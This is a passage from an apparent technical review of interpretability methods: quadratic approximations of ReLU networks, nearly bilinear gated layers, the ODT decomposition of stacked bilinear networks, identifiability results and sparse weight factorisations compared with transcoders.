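For a single Gaussian distribution, the interaction matrix for class $k$ simplifies to

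$$Q_k=\frac12\sum_a (W_2)_{ka}\,\frac{\varphi(\mu_a/\sigma_a)}{\sigma_a}\,w_aw_a^\top$$

where $w_a$ is the list of weights into neuron $a$. Each ReLU neuron contributes one squared pattern, its own weights. A neuron that is almost always on or almost always off contributes almost nothing, since it behaves like a linear function on nearly all inputs. $Q_k$ is symmetric, so it splits into eigenvectors in the same way as the matrix of a bilinear layer, with one extra image per class for the linear part.

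### One neuron, and then two

Take a single neuron with one input $x$, a weight of 1 and no bias, and let $x$ have mean 0 and variance 1. The neuron is active half the time, so the slope is 0.5. Its average output is $\varphi(0)=0.399$, and the quadratic coefficient is half of that. The approximations are

$$0.399+0.5x\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.199+0.5x+0.199x^2$$

| $x$ | ReLU | Linear | Quadratic |
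|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −2.10 | 2.69 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.90 | 7.69 |

The neuron's output has a variance of 0.341. The linear approximation explains 73% of this (0.25), and the quadratic term adds $1/(4\pi)$, or 0.080, bringing the total to 97%. The same two terms appear in an expansion of ReLU in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026). The general formula in *Rate of Convergence of Polynomial Networks to Gaussian Processes* (2021) implies that a cubic term would add nothing and a quartic term about two percentage points, so going beyond a quadratic would gain little for this neuron.

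These approximations fit well because the neuron is active half the time. A quadratic fits worst when a neuron responds to something rare. With a bias of −2, for example, the neuron is active on only 2.3% of inputs, and the linear approximation explains 9% of the variance and the quadratic 35%.

The two-pixel network from the start of this report, which computes $|x_1-x_2|$, shows what the quadratic term can add. Multiplying its weight matrices gave a blank image, and the best linear approximation is blank too, because both neurons are active half the time and their patterns cancel. The best quadratic approximation for independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1 is

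$$0.564+0.282\,(x_1-x_2)^2$$

It explains 88% of the variance. Its one eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue lies along $(1,-1)$, which is the contrast that the network measures.

### Fitting an MNIST network

Belrose and Rigg trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on MNIST. They modelled the images as a mixture of ten Gaussians, one per digit, each with the mean and covariance of that digit's images. They cite earlier work in which people found samples from such a mixture hard to tell from real digits.

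The linear approximation for this mixture has an exact formula, but an exact quadratic fit was infeasible to compute. A 784-pixel image has $784\times785/2=307{,}720$ pairwise products, counting squares. Least squares needs the covariance of every product with every other, a matrix of about 95 billion entries. At four bytes each, the entries take up roughly 380 gigabytes, more than the graphics card under consideration could hold. The time to solve the system also grows with the cube of the number of products.

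This difficulty disappears if the pixels are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, because the products are then uncorrelated and each coefficient has its own short formula. Belrose and Rigg calculated the quadratic under this assumption, then tuned it by gradient descent on samples from the Gaussian mixture. Every local minimum of the tuning problem is a global one, so the result should be close to the best quadratic, though random sampling left visible noise in their error curves.

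The tuned quadratic explains over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs at the end of training. Belrose and Rigg measured this on samples from the Gaussian mixture they tuned it on, not on real digits. Real digits may resemble the samples closely enough for the figure to carry over, but this measurement doesn't establish that. Belrose and Rigg also used KL divergence to compare the predicted probabilities, which don't change when all ten logits shift equally, and found a similar trend over most of training.

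### Nonlinearity during training

They repeated the fit on copies of the network saved throughout training, which shows when the network stops being nearly linear. The share of variance that the linear approximation misses starts to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and keeps rising until about step 4,000. The share that the quadratic approximation misses hardly changes over this period. At 64 images per step, steps 500 to 4,000 run from about half a pass through the training data to a little over four passes.

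Belrose and Rigg call this a quadratic phase, in which the network learns to use relationships between pairs of pixels. That is a reasonable reading, since a quadratic can express almost everything the network gains. The exact timing is less informative, because their learning rate was still increasing during the first 1,000 steps. They also saw the network become simpler in the first few hundred steps, but this effect disappeared when they used KL divergence.

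They track the linear image and the top eigenvector for one digit, the 3, over an extra-long training run. Both begin as noise and come to resemble a 3, the eigenvector later than the linear image. Both are clearest between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps, after which the network overfits and artefacts appear. Eigenvectors of an ordinary ReLU classifier can therefore look like digits, although one digit is little evidence of how often they do. As with bilinear classifiers, whether the pictures are readable depends on when and how training stops.

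### Removing directions from the images

Belrose and Rigg tested whether the approximation captures what the ReLU network relies on by removing pixel patterns from the test images. They took the SVD of the linear approximation's weights, which gives ten patterns in order of size, and removed the part of every image that lies along the largest of them. Removing four patterns reduced the ReLU network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to near chance, although people could still read the digits.

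The linear approximation has to fall to chance in this test, because without those ten patterns it gives the same logits for every image. The ReLU network could still have used the other 774 dimensions, so its collapse is strong evidence that the linear approximation finds directions the network depends on.

The test provides much less evidence about the quadratic part. Belrose and Rigg write in their conclusion that they built adversarial examples from both linear and quadratic features, but the attack they describe uses only the linear weights. The quadratic approximation's accuracy did fall along with the network's. The quadratic terms may rely on the same ten directions, or they may only be useful when the linear terms have their usual values, and either would produce the same curve. In the two-pixel network, where the linear part is blank, the test would have nothing to remove even though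 the entire output is nonlinear. A direct test would remove the top eigenvectors of the quadratic part and leave the ten linear patterns in place. This would also help show whether the eigenvectors explain anything that the linear images don't.

### A gate that is almost bilinear

Instead of approximating an existing network, one can change the architecture a little less than Pearce and colleagues did. Abohwo and Mosen aimed for the accuracy of ordinary gated layers together with the readable eigenvectors of bilinear ones. Their layer is

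$$(Wx)\odot q(Vx),\qquad q(y)=\frac{y-c\,\mathrm{sgn}(y)}{1+\lambda|y|}$$

with $\lambda=0.5$ and $c=0.01$. They call $q$ Signed Quadratic Shrink. Setting both constants to zero gives back the bilinear layer. Purely quadratic functions have very small gradients for small inputs and very large ones for large inputs, and the denominator deals with the large ones. It turns an input of 1 into 0.66 and an input of 10 into 1.67, and the output never reaches 2.

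They compared five versions of a two-layer classifier, which differ only in the function applied to $Vx$. These are the averages of five runs at the end of training:

| Function | MNIST loss | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST loss | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bilinear) | 0.143 | 97.8% | 0.567 | 84.6% |
| ReLU | 0.131 | 97.7% | 0.532 | 84.2% |
| Signed Quadratic Shrink | 0.083 | 97.9% | 0.389 | 86.2% |
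| Swish (SwiGLU) | 0.073 | 97.8% | 0.361 | 86.8% |
| GELU | 0.068 | 97.9% | 0.360 | 86.8% |

On digits, the accuracies are too close to tell apart. On clothing, the new function closes about 70% of the gap between the bilinear layer and GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. Abohwo and Mosen write at one point that their function reached the lowest final loss, but in their table GELU and SwiGLU have lower losses on both datasets. In a small language model trained on children's stories, the new function had the lowest perplexity, a measure of prediction error: 7.63, compared with 7.65 for ReLU and 7.80 for the bilinear layer.

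It isn't clear how much accuracy bilinear layers lose by omitting the gate's activation function. Sharkey described them as only slightly behind SwiGLU, and *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* cites two papers for the view that the omission has a negligible effect on accuracy. The results on clothing images suggest that the effect is sometimes larger.

The drawback is the loss of exactness mentioned earlier. Since $q$ halves an input of 2 and divides an input of 10 by six, neurons with large values of $Vx$ have less effect than their weights alone would imply. Abohwo and Mosen don't measure how much of the layer's output the eigenvectors account for. Belrose and Rigg's method extends to gated layers and could measure this. The eigenvectors look like digits and clothes, but Abohwo and Mosen chose the constants partly to make the eigenvectors readable, and they trained with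 pixel noise of size 1, the level at which Pearce and colleagues had found the most digit-like patterns.

### When the fit is poor

The contributions of a quadratic approximation's eigenvectors add up to the approximation's logit, which differs from the network's, though on MNIST the difference is small on average. Other networks can be much further from quadratic, and Belrose and Rigg acknowledge that their approach is then of little use, because higher-degree polynomials have too many coefficients to be practical.

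*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) measured this in 36 MLP layers from three small language models, using activations on real text. The best linear approximation explained from 22% to over 99% of a layer's output variance. Adding a quadratic term of rank 16 typically raised that by less than one percentage point, and by 13 at most. This test is narrower than Belrose and Rigg's, because their quadratic has no limit on its rank, but it suggests that the MNIST result does not transfer easily.

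Whipp also found that a close approximation of a layer can still be a poor replacement for it. In the first layer of one model, the linear approximation explained 96% of the variance, yet replacing the layer with it raised perplexity by 76. Adding the quadratic term reduced the increase to 43, although the variance explained rose by only 0.2 percentage points. The few per cent that an approximation misses can therefore matter a great deal to later layers.

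Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, tried higher degrees on two layers of GPT-2. Balogh subtracted the best linear approximation and fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the remainder, using the 10% of tokens where the remainder was largest. The polynomials explained at most 6% of the remaining variance in one layer and 26% in the other. Balogh attributes this to some neurons acting as switches. One neuron in the last layer is active on 11% of the text, mostly when seven other neurons are inactive. This fits the calculation above for a rarely active neuron, but Balogh compressed the inputs to 50 dimensions before fitting, which may have discarded information the polynomials needed.

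Neurons that rarely activate can be the most important part of a classifier to check. A hidden neuron that detects a backdoor trigger would almost never be active on Gaussian samples without the trigger, so the fitted quadratic could omit it and still explain nearly all the variance.

### Several layers

Depth makes the problem worse in two ways. First, errors in one layer change the inputs of later layers. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that replacing one block of the language model Mistral 7B with a linear map raised perplexity by 1.71, but replacing five in sequence raised it by 151, while the variance explained fell from 94% to 60%. Each replacement shifted the activations away from those that the next map fit well.

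Degrees also multiply across layers. Two quadratic layers make a polynomial of degree four, and 784 pixels have about 16 billion products of four pixels. *NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) had already converted deep networks into polynomials by expanding each activation function as a Taylor series around zero. Keeping terms up to degree three in each of four hidden layers gives degree $3^4=81$, so the researchers cap the overall degree at two or three and expect the remaining terms to be negligible. They tested the method on tabular data with few variables and left images to future work.

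A Taylor series is accurate only near its centre, so Morala and colleagues also limit the size of the weights during training. *nn2poly* (2024), which describes their software, reports that without such limits the polynomial's predictions can diverge greatly from the network's. Least squares spreads the error over the whole range of likely inputs, but it also fails outside that range. In the one-neuron example, an input of −5 gives 2.69 instead of 0.

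Encryption that allows computation on encrypted data supports only additions and multiplications, so networks that run on such data have to use polynomials in place of ReLU. Chielle, Alam and colleagues (2025) note in *PAPER* that shallow networks with quadratic activations exceed 98% on MNIST, but that in deep networks the values drift out of the range where the quadratic resembles ReLU and then grow out of control. They trained an 18-layer network with quadratic activations on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 11 to 15%, close to chance, when training put little or no penalty on values outside the range from −2 to 2, and about 93.5% with a stronger penalty. A deep network can therefore work well with quadratics, but this one was trained with them, which is not an option for someone interpreting an existing ReLU network.

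## Low-rank structure across several layers

A network with several bilinear layers is a polynomial, so splitting it into parts requires no approximation. But splitting it one eigenvector at a time produces the tree described earlier, which grows exponentially with depth. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) instead look for the few directions at each connection between layers that matter most to the whole network.

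### What a layer's own SVD can miss

The SVD of a single layer ranks directions by how large they are in that layer's output. Later layers may amplify a small direction or ignore a large one. Take a network with two pixels and two bilinear layers. The first layer computes $h_1=10x_1^2$ and $h_2=x_2^2$, and the second computes

$$z=0.001\,h_1^2+h_2^2=0.1\,x_1^4+x_2^4$$

The first layer, written as a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of pixels, has singular values 10 and 1. A rank-one SVD therefore keeps $h_1$, which has very little weight in the second layer. This leaves $0.1x_1^4$, which accounts for about 1% of the polynomial's squared weights. Keeping $h_2$ instead would have preserved 99%.

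Whitening doesn't solve this problem, because it adjusts for a layer's inputs but not for what later layers do with its outputs. Weighting errors by their effect on the loss accounts for later layers, but it requires data.

The factor of 10 is also arbitrary. A network with $h_1=x_1^2$ and $z=0.1h_1^2+h_2^2$ computes the same polynomial, but its first layer has two equal singular values. With $h_1=0.1x_1^2$ and $z=10h_1^2+h_2^2$, the SVD would keep $h_2$. So the SVD can give three different answers for the same function. Two-factor forms and tensor trains have the same freedom to rescale one part and compensate in the next. CompInterp, an online tutorial by the same group, uses this freedom to put the directions in order of importance.

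### Stacked bilinear layers

Dooms and colleagues call their architecture a χ-net. It has the same design as the MNIST classifiers, but with $L$ bilinear layers of width $h$ between the embedding and the output matrix. Each layer multiplies pairs of weighted sums, so if its inputs are polynomials of degree $d$, its outputs have degree $2d$. The embedding has degree 1, so the degree is 2 after one layer, 4 after two and $2^L$ after $L$ layers.

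Without biases, every term in an $L$-layer network would have degree exactly $2^L$, so a two-layer network with a single input pixel could only compute multiples of $x^4$. Dooms and colleagues therefore append a constant 1 to the input, which allows terms of every degree up to $2^L$. They consider this important because real problems often depend on low-degree terms.

High degrees also make training unstable. Doubling the input of a three-layer network without biases multiplies its output by $2^8$, or 256. For their image classifier, the researchers divide the activations by an average size during training and then fold this number into the neighbouring weights, so the finished network is still an exact polynomial.

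In principle, a single tensor could represent the whole network. For three layers and a 32 by 32 greyscale image, this tensor would take eight copies of the image as input and have about $10^{24}$ entries per class. The layers represent it compactly as a tree, in which each layer combines two copies of the output of the layer below.

### Orthogonalise, diagonalise, truncate

The algorithm of Dooms and colleagues, called ODT after its three steps, finds the important directions of the large tensor without building it. It assumes that each layer's tensor is already symmetric in its two inputs.

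Orthogonalisation starts at the embedding matrix $E$ and writes it as $E=RQ$, where $R is a small square matrix and the rows of $Q$ are perpendicular and have length one. $Q$ replaces the embedding, and $R$ moves into the first bilinear layer, where it multiplies both copies of the input. The algorithm then flattens that layer into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, splits it in the same way, and moves the new $R$ into the next layer. The last $R$ goes into the output matrix, and the logits stay the same throughout.

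In the two-pixel example, $R$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal. The first layer becomes $q_1=x_1^2$ and $q_2=x_2^2$, and the second becomes $0.1q_1^2+q_2^2$. The misleading factor of 10 is gone from the first layer, and the second layer's weights now show how much each direction matters.

Diagonalisation works from the output downward. At each connection, it calculates a Gram matrix, which measures how strongly the logits depend on each direction there. For the output matrix $U$, the Gram matrix is $U^\top U$. Below layer $i$ it is

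$$(G_i)_{jj'}=\sum_{a,a',k}f_{ajk}\,(G_{i+1})_{aa'}\,f_{a'j'k}$$

Here $f_{ajk}$ is the weight that layer $i$ gives to the product of inputs $j$ and $k$ in its output $a$. The layers below don't appear in the formula because their rows are now perpendicular and have length one. All copies of a layer share one Gram matrix, so the amount of computation grows with the number of layers, not the size of the tree.

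The eigenvectors of $G_i$ are the directions at that connection, and the eigenvalues are their squared contributions to the whole tensor. In the example, $G$ has 0.01 and 1 on its diagonal, so $q_2$ now comes first.

Truncation keeps the $r_i$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues at each connection and shrinks the layers on either side to match. This adapts the older hierarchical SVD. *Learning with tree-based tensor formats* (Grelier, Nouy and Chevreuil, 2018) uses the same combination of orthogonalisation and Gram matrices for trees whose branches each receive different variables, whereas every branch of a χ-net receives the same image.

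### Error and cost

Suppose one cuts a single connection and drops some directions there. The squared error in the tensor is then the sum of the dropped eigenvalues. The connection below layer $i$ appears $2^{L+1-i}$ times in the tree, counting the output matrix as layer $L+1$, and the errors add up to at most

$$\|T-T'\|^2\le\sum_{i=1}^{L+1}2^{L+1-i}\sum_{j>r_i}\lambda_{ij}$$

where $\lambda_{ij}$ is the $j$-th eigenvalue of $G_i$. This is the usual form of the bound for hierarchical SVDs, as in *Adaptive Near-Optimal Rank Tensor Approximation for High-Dimensional Operator Equations* (2013). A three-layer network has 15 connections in its tree. To keep the relative error below 10%, it is enough to drop at most $0.01/15$, or 0.07%, of the eigenvalue total at each one.

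Dooms and colleagues print this condition with squared eigenvalues, which makes it too lenient. Suppose a connection has one eigenvalue of 1 and a hundred of 0.01. Dropping the small ones removes 1% of the sum of squares, so by the printed condition the relative error of a three-layer network would stay below 39%. But the small eigenvalues make up half of the sum of the unsquared eigenvalues, so the actual error is at least 71%.

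The truncated network may not be the best one of its size, and finding the best one is NP-hard, according to *Tensor completion in hierarchical tensor representations* (2014). With 15 connections, the bound above implies that the truncated network's error is at most $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, times the smallest possible error. *Linear Systems and Eigenvalue Problems* (2026) reports that bounds based on a sequence of SVDs like this are still the best known in general. These guarantees apply to the tensor's error, and Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the classifier's loss for future work.

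The running time is proportional to $L\cdot h^4$, because each flattened layer is an $h$ by $h^2$ matrix and splitting it takes about $h^4$ operations. At width 256 that is about four billion operations per layer, which current hardware can do quickly. Memory becomes a problem sooner, because each layer's full tensor has $h^3$ entries, which is 17 million at width 256 but 69 billion at width 4,096. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues reuse the Gram recursion to calculate tensor similarity, and their version for bilinear layers needs only products of ordinary matrices.

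### A three-layer classifier of house numbers

Dooms and colleagues tested the algorithm on greyscale SVHN images. They chose SVHN because linear models do fairly well on MNIST, whereas a linear model reached only 23% accuracy on SVHN. They trained a network with three bilinear layers of width 256 on the standard and extra training digits, about 604,000 in total, with noise on the inputs and strong weight decay. The network reached about 85% accuracy on the test set.

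The researchers could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. Removing 90% leaves about 26 of the 256 dimensions at each connection if the cuts are spread evenly. The loss changed less smoothly and dipped after about 90% of the dimensions were gone. The researchers suggest, without testing it, that the network has a core that generalises well and a long tail of spurious correlations, and that removing part of the tail is worse than removing all of it.

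They also compared the effective number of dimensions with that from an SVD of each layer:

| Connection | SVD of each layer | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The very large gap supports the argument that low-rank structure can be invisible in single layers. But the small numbers need some care, partly because Dooms and colleagues don't give the formula for effective dimension. The last connection feeds only ten logits, so ODT could not have found more than ten dimensions there, while the SVD of layer 3 has no such limit. The constant input accounts for most of the weight at the early connections, so an effective dimension of 2.1 doesn't mean that two image patterns are enough. Without the constant, the effective dimension is about 14 at every layer.

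Products with the constant are linear, and they make up about 90% of the norm of the first two layers' interaction matrices. These layers therefore mostly form weighted sums of pixels, which the third layer multiplies in pairs, although the network could have computed a polynomial of degree eight. If the first two layers were exactly linear, the network would reduce to a single bilinear layer like the one in the MNIST classifiers.

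That would also explain why accuracy rose only from 83.8% with one layer to 85.4% with three. However, a part's share of the weights can differ from its share of the behaviour, and Dooms and colleagues don't report how accurate the network would be if its first two layers kept only their linear part.

### Strokes and digits again

The rows of the diagonalised embedding are pixel patterns. Some look like rough digits and others like edge detectors at particular places. *Deep Interpretable Models*, an online summary of the work by Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, points out that the first two layers combine only a handful of these patterns at a time, although the algorithm is designed to produce low rank, not sparsity. The third layer is denser.

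The researchers split the third layer into eigenvectors for each logit, as Pearce and colleagues did for MNIST, and traced them back to the pixels through the linear part of the earlier layers to get one set of pictures per digit. The top eigenvector of each digit resembles that digit. For the 2, 5 and 8, which they show in more detail, the first positive eigenvector is often a typical example of the digit and the second its most prominent stroke. Negative eigenvectors tend to show strokes that would turn the digit into another one, such as a stroke that closes the top of a 5 and makes it a 9.

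These descriptions are close to those of the MNIST eigenvectors, even though SVHN is a much harder dataset. But the pictures are no longer exact, because the tracing leaves out the nonlinear part of the first two layers.

Looking at only the top few patterns can also give the wrong impression of a prediction. Dooms and colleagues work through one example, an image of a 3 that nearly looks like a 9. The pattern with the largest positive effect belongs to the 9, so someone who looked only at that pattern would predict the wrong digit. The network still classifies the image as a 3, by a small margin, because a long tail of negative patterns lowers the logit for the 9.

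### The cost in accuracy

In their abstract, Dooms and colleagues write that χ-nets "retain equal accuracy" compared with ordinary networks. Their own results on SVHN don't quite support this:

| Hidden layers | χ-net | ReLU network | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 |

The ReLU network is more accurate at every depth, by well over the sampling uncertainty of about 0.4 points for a test set of 26,032 images. With three layers, the χ-net makes about 15% more errors than the ReLU network. It takes four bilinear layers to match two ReLU layers. The phrase "near-parity" in the paper's appendix is a fairer description.

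The gap may depend on how much data is available. Dooms and colleagues found that ReLU networks improve with more passes through the same data, while χ-nets sometimes don't. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (2026), Logan Riggs tested language models with 500 million parameters, a setting where fresh data is plentiful. Riggs reports that a version with bilinear layers and a similar change to the attention mechanism needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Allowing for caveats, Riggs puts the true figure between 15% worse and 10% better.

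According to its website, CompInterp (2025), the group is extending the method to convolutional networks and transformers. In a 2026 survey of tensor methods for language models, Tarasov and colleagues still rank interpretability as the second least developed use, ahead of only tokenisation (splitting text into word fragments).

### Whether the parts are unique

ODT solves the problem of arbitrary scaling. Inserting a matrix and its inverse at a connection doesn't change the large tensor, so it doesn't change the directions the algorithm finds, provided no two eigenvalues are equal. But different tensors might compute the same function, so two quite different sets of weights that produce the same logits could still have different components.

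Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, studied this question for networks whose neurons raise a weighted sum to a fixed power. Reordering the neurons in a layer, or rescaling a neuron and compensating in the next layer, never changes the network's function. A network is identifiable if, for almost all weights, these are essentially the only changes that preserve the function. Finite identifiability is a weaker property that allows a finite number of other solutions.

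With one hidden layer, such a network is a CP decomposition with repeated patterns, so a condition like Kruskal's applies. If there are $d_0$ inputs, $d_1$ neurons and $d_2$ outputs, the weights are unique when the power $r$ satisfies

$$r\ge\frac{2d_1-\min(d_1,d_2)}{\min(d_0,d_1)-1}$$

For 784 pixels, 100 neurons and ten digits, the right-hand side is $190/99$, or 1.92, so squaring is enough.

Their main theorem extends this to deep networks. The whole network is finitely identifiable if every pair of neighbouring layers is, with each pair's number of inputs capped at the width of the narrowest earlier layer. It follows that networks with squared activations are finitely identifiable when no layer is wider than the one before it and there are at least two outputs. A squared layer with $n$ inputs and more than $n(n+1)/2$ neurons is not identifiable, because a symmetric $n$ by $n$ matrix has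 only $n(n+1)/2$ independent entries.

A ReLU network can be unidentifiable as a whole even when each pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs a three-layer example. The second layer's outputs stay in a limited range where every neuron in the third layer is always active, so the third layer acts as a linear map. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the results for ReLU networks as only partial.

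Finitely many solutions can still mean more than one. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that deep networks typically have just one, but they give an exception for particular weights. Two networks both compute the outputs $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2$ and $(x_1^2-x_2^2)^2$. One begins by squaring $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately. The other begins by squaring $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, combines the results into $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $2x_1x_2$, and relies on the identity

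$$(x_1^2-x_2^2)^2=(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2-(2x_1x_2)^2$$

ODT would give different answers for these two networks. At the connection between the two squaring steps, the Gram eigenvalues are 4 and 4 for the first network but 8 and 4 for the second. The answers can differ because the algorithm makes each layer symmetric separately. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that making the whole tensor symmetric would remove the ambiguity, but would destroy the tree structure and require building the full tensor.

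The theorems don't apply directly to bilinear layers. A bilinear neuron splits into two squares, as the AND rule did, so a layer of 256 bilinear neurons is a layer of 512 squares whose output weights are tied together in pairs. A theorem that holds for almost all weights needn't hold for weights tied in this way. The squares also aren't unique, because doubling one of a neuron's two weighted sums and halving the other leaves their product unchanged but gives two different squares. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026) notes that swapping the two sums also leaves the product unchanged, but that the activation function in an ordinary gated layer generally prevents such a swap.

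Small changes to the architecture can make the weights much closer to unique. Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026), in *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable*, add a skip connection to each layer, so that a layer's output is its input plus the squares it computes. In such networks without biases, for almost all weights, the only way to change the weights without changing the network's function is to flip the sign of all the weights into a neuron. Reordering the neurons changes the function because each neuron adds its output to a fixed position. For networks without skip connections, one known proof that only reordering and rescaling neurons preserve the function requires activations with powers above 1.5 million at a width of 256.

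Trained networks may also be close to the exceptions that these theorems exclude. Usevich and colleagues prove that if a narrower network can compute a function, a wider one can compute it in infinitely many ways. The SVHN classifier kept its accuracy without 70% of its dimensions, so much of its width may be unnecessary in this sense. Dooms and colleagues don't report comparing the components of separately trained networks, which would show how much this matters in practice.

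## Sparse factors of weights and components used on few inputs

The algorithm of Dooms and colleagues reduces a network to a few directions at each connection, but each direction may involve every pixel or neuron in the layer below. Other methods allow hundreds or thousands of components and limit either how many nonzero numbers each one contains or how many are used on any one input. Researchers have mostly developed these methods on language models and toy networks with a known solution. Only one of the results below comes from an image classifier.

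### Sparse entries and sparse use

A layer that doubles each of two pixels has two simple exact splits:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the two pixels of every image are either equal, as in $(1,1)$, or opposite, as in $(1,-1)$. In the split into single entries, three of the four numbers in each component are zero, but both components contribute to the output for every image. The components of the other split have no zeros, but only one of them contributes for any given image. For example, the component of all ones produces the whole output $(2,2)$ for the image $(1,1)$.

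If only one pixel were ever lit at a time, the split into single entries would also have sparse use, and the other split would not. Looking for sparse entries therefore requires only the weights, while sparse use also depends on the inputs.

### Two sparse factors for each matrix

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for sparse entries. They rewrite a weight matrix as a product of two matrices with many zeros:

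$$W\approx AB,\qquad Wx\approx\sum_i a_i\,(b_i\cdot x)$$

Here $b_i$ is a row of $B$ and $a_i$ is the matching column of $A$. Each pair forms a unit that reads from the inputs where $b_i$ is nonzero and writes to the outputs where $a_i$ is nonzero. A unit is a rank-one component, like a term of the SVD, but units need not be perpendicular. The method limits the number of nonzero entries instead of the rank.

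Sparse factors can work where low rank fails. For example, suppose 16 inputs are arranged in a 4 by 4 grid. The matrix $B$ replaces the four numbers in each row with four sums and differences of them, such as $p+q+r+s$ and $p-q+r-s$, and $A$ does the same within each column. The product $AB$ has 256 entries, all 1 or −1, and its 16 singular values are equal, so each component dropped from the SVD loses one sixteenth of the matrix's squared norm. But $A$ and $B$ reproduce the matrix exactly with 64 nonzero entries each, or 128 in total.

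For trained weights the match is approximate. The method minimises the average of $\|Wx-ABx\|^2$ over a sample of real activations, with at most $K$ nonzero entries in $A$ and $B$ together. Finding the best solution is NP-hard, so Yan and colleagues use a heuristic from work on model compression. It starts with the identity matrix as one factor and a rescaled copy of $W$, with its smallest entries set to zero, as the other. It then improves each factor in turn while holding the other fixed, and repeats this 40 times for the language model GPT-2. Each improvement alternates between a least-squares fit and a step that keeps only the largest entries, and carries forward the difference between the two results as a correction. A final fit adjusts the nonzero values of one factor while keeping the positions of the zeros fixed.

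The factors are sparse only relative to the original matrix. The main test matrix in GPT-2 maps 3,072 neurons to 768 outputs. When the factors have half as many nonzero entries as that matrix, split over 768 units, an average unit still reads from 1,344 neurons and writes to 192 outputs. Few people could understand such a unit by looking at its weights.

### Fidelity and data needs

The main comparison is with transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network with many hidden units, which learns to imitate a layer while keeping only a few of those units active at a time:

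$$\mathrm{layer}(x)\approx\sum_j\mathrm{ReLU}(e_j\cdot x+c_j)\,d_j+d_0$$

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in a network, while a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) compared the two on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that transcoders did at least as well on interpretability, sparsity and fidelity.

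Yan and colleagues measured fidelity by how much the loss of GPT-2 rises when a replacement takes the place of one matrix:

| Replacement | Tokens of text used | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors, half the nonzero entries | 16,384 | 0.0009 |
| Sparse factors, a quarter of the nonzero entries | 16,384 | 0.0083 |
| Transcoder, 3,072 units | 2,048,000 | 0.0005 |
| Transcoder, 12,288 units | 2,048,000 | 0.0010 |

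The sparse factors match the wider transcoder with 0.8% of the data. On a matrix from Qwen3.5-27B, 2,048 tokens were enough for the sparse factors, compared with 67 million or more for the transcoders.

The difference is unsurprising, because the sparse factors start from the matrix itself, while a transcoder has to learn it from examples. A version of the method that uses no text came closer to the weights than the standard version, with a relative error of 0.366 instead of 0.415 at a quarter of the nonzero entries, but it raised the loss more. The test also uses transcoders in an unusual way, since they normally replace a whole MLP layer, including its nonlinearity. When Yan and colleagues replaced a whole layer, the sparse factors raised the loss by 0.0040 and a transcoder raised it by 0.0035, though the factorisation still needed far less text.

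Errors accumulate when many matrices change at once. Factorising all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 gave a loss of 3.90, and training the nonzero values further on 16 million tokens lowered it to 3.44. Yan and colleagues compare this with a model trained with sparse weights from the start, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. That model had the same number of nonzero weights and reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens. The 16 million tokens exclude the text GPT-2 was originally trained on. The further training also moves the factors away from the original weights, so the result is partly a new model.

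### Circuit tests

Yan and colleagues find the units behind a task by ranking them with a gradient-based estimate of how much each one favours the right answer over wrong ones. They test whether the top $k$ units are sufficient by fixing all the others at their average values and measuring how much of the task score remains. To test whether the top units are necessary, they fix those at their averages instead and measure how far the score falls. The four tasks included choosing a later year and choosing the right name in a sentence with two people.

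In a version that set removed units to zero, keeping the full score on the year task took 12,303 connections with sparse factors and 184,320 with a transcoder, about 15 times as many. Much of this gap comes from counting connections instead of units. Each transcoder unit has 3,840 connections, while the sparse units average 768. The transcoder circuit therefore has 48 units and the sparse circuit about 16, a threefold difference.

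An exact SVD of the same matrix and an exact factorisation with random perpendicular directions also needed more connections than the sparse factors. Both were competitive in the number of units on the two-person task and on part of another task, so sparsity helps more with the number of connections than with the number of units.

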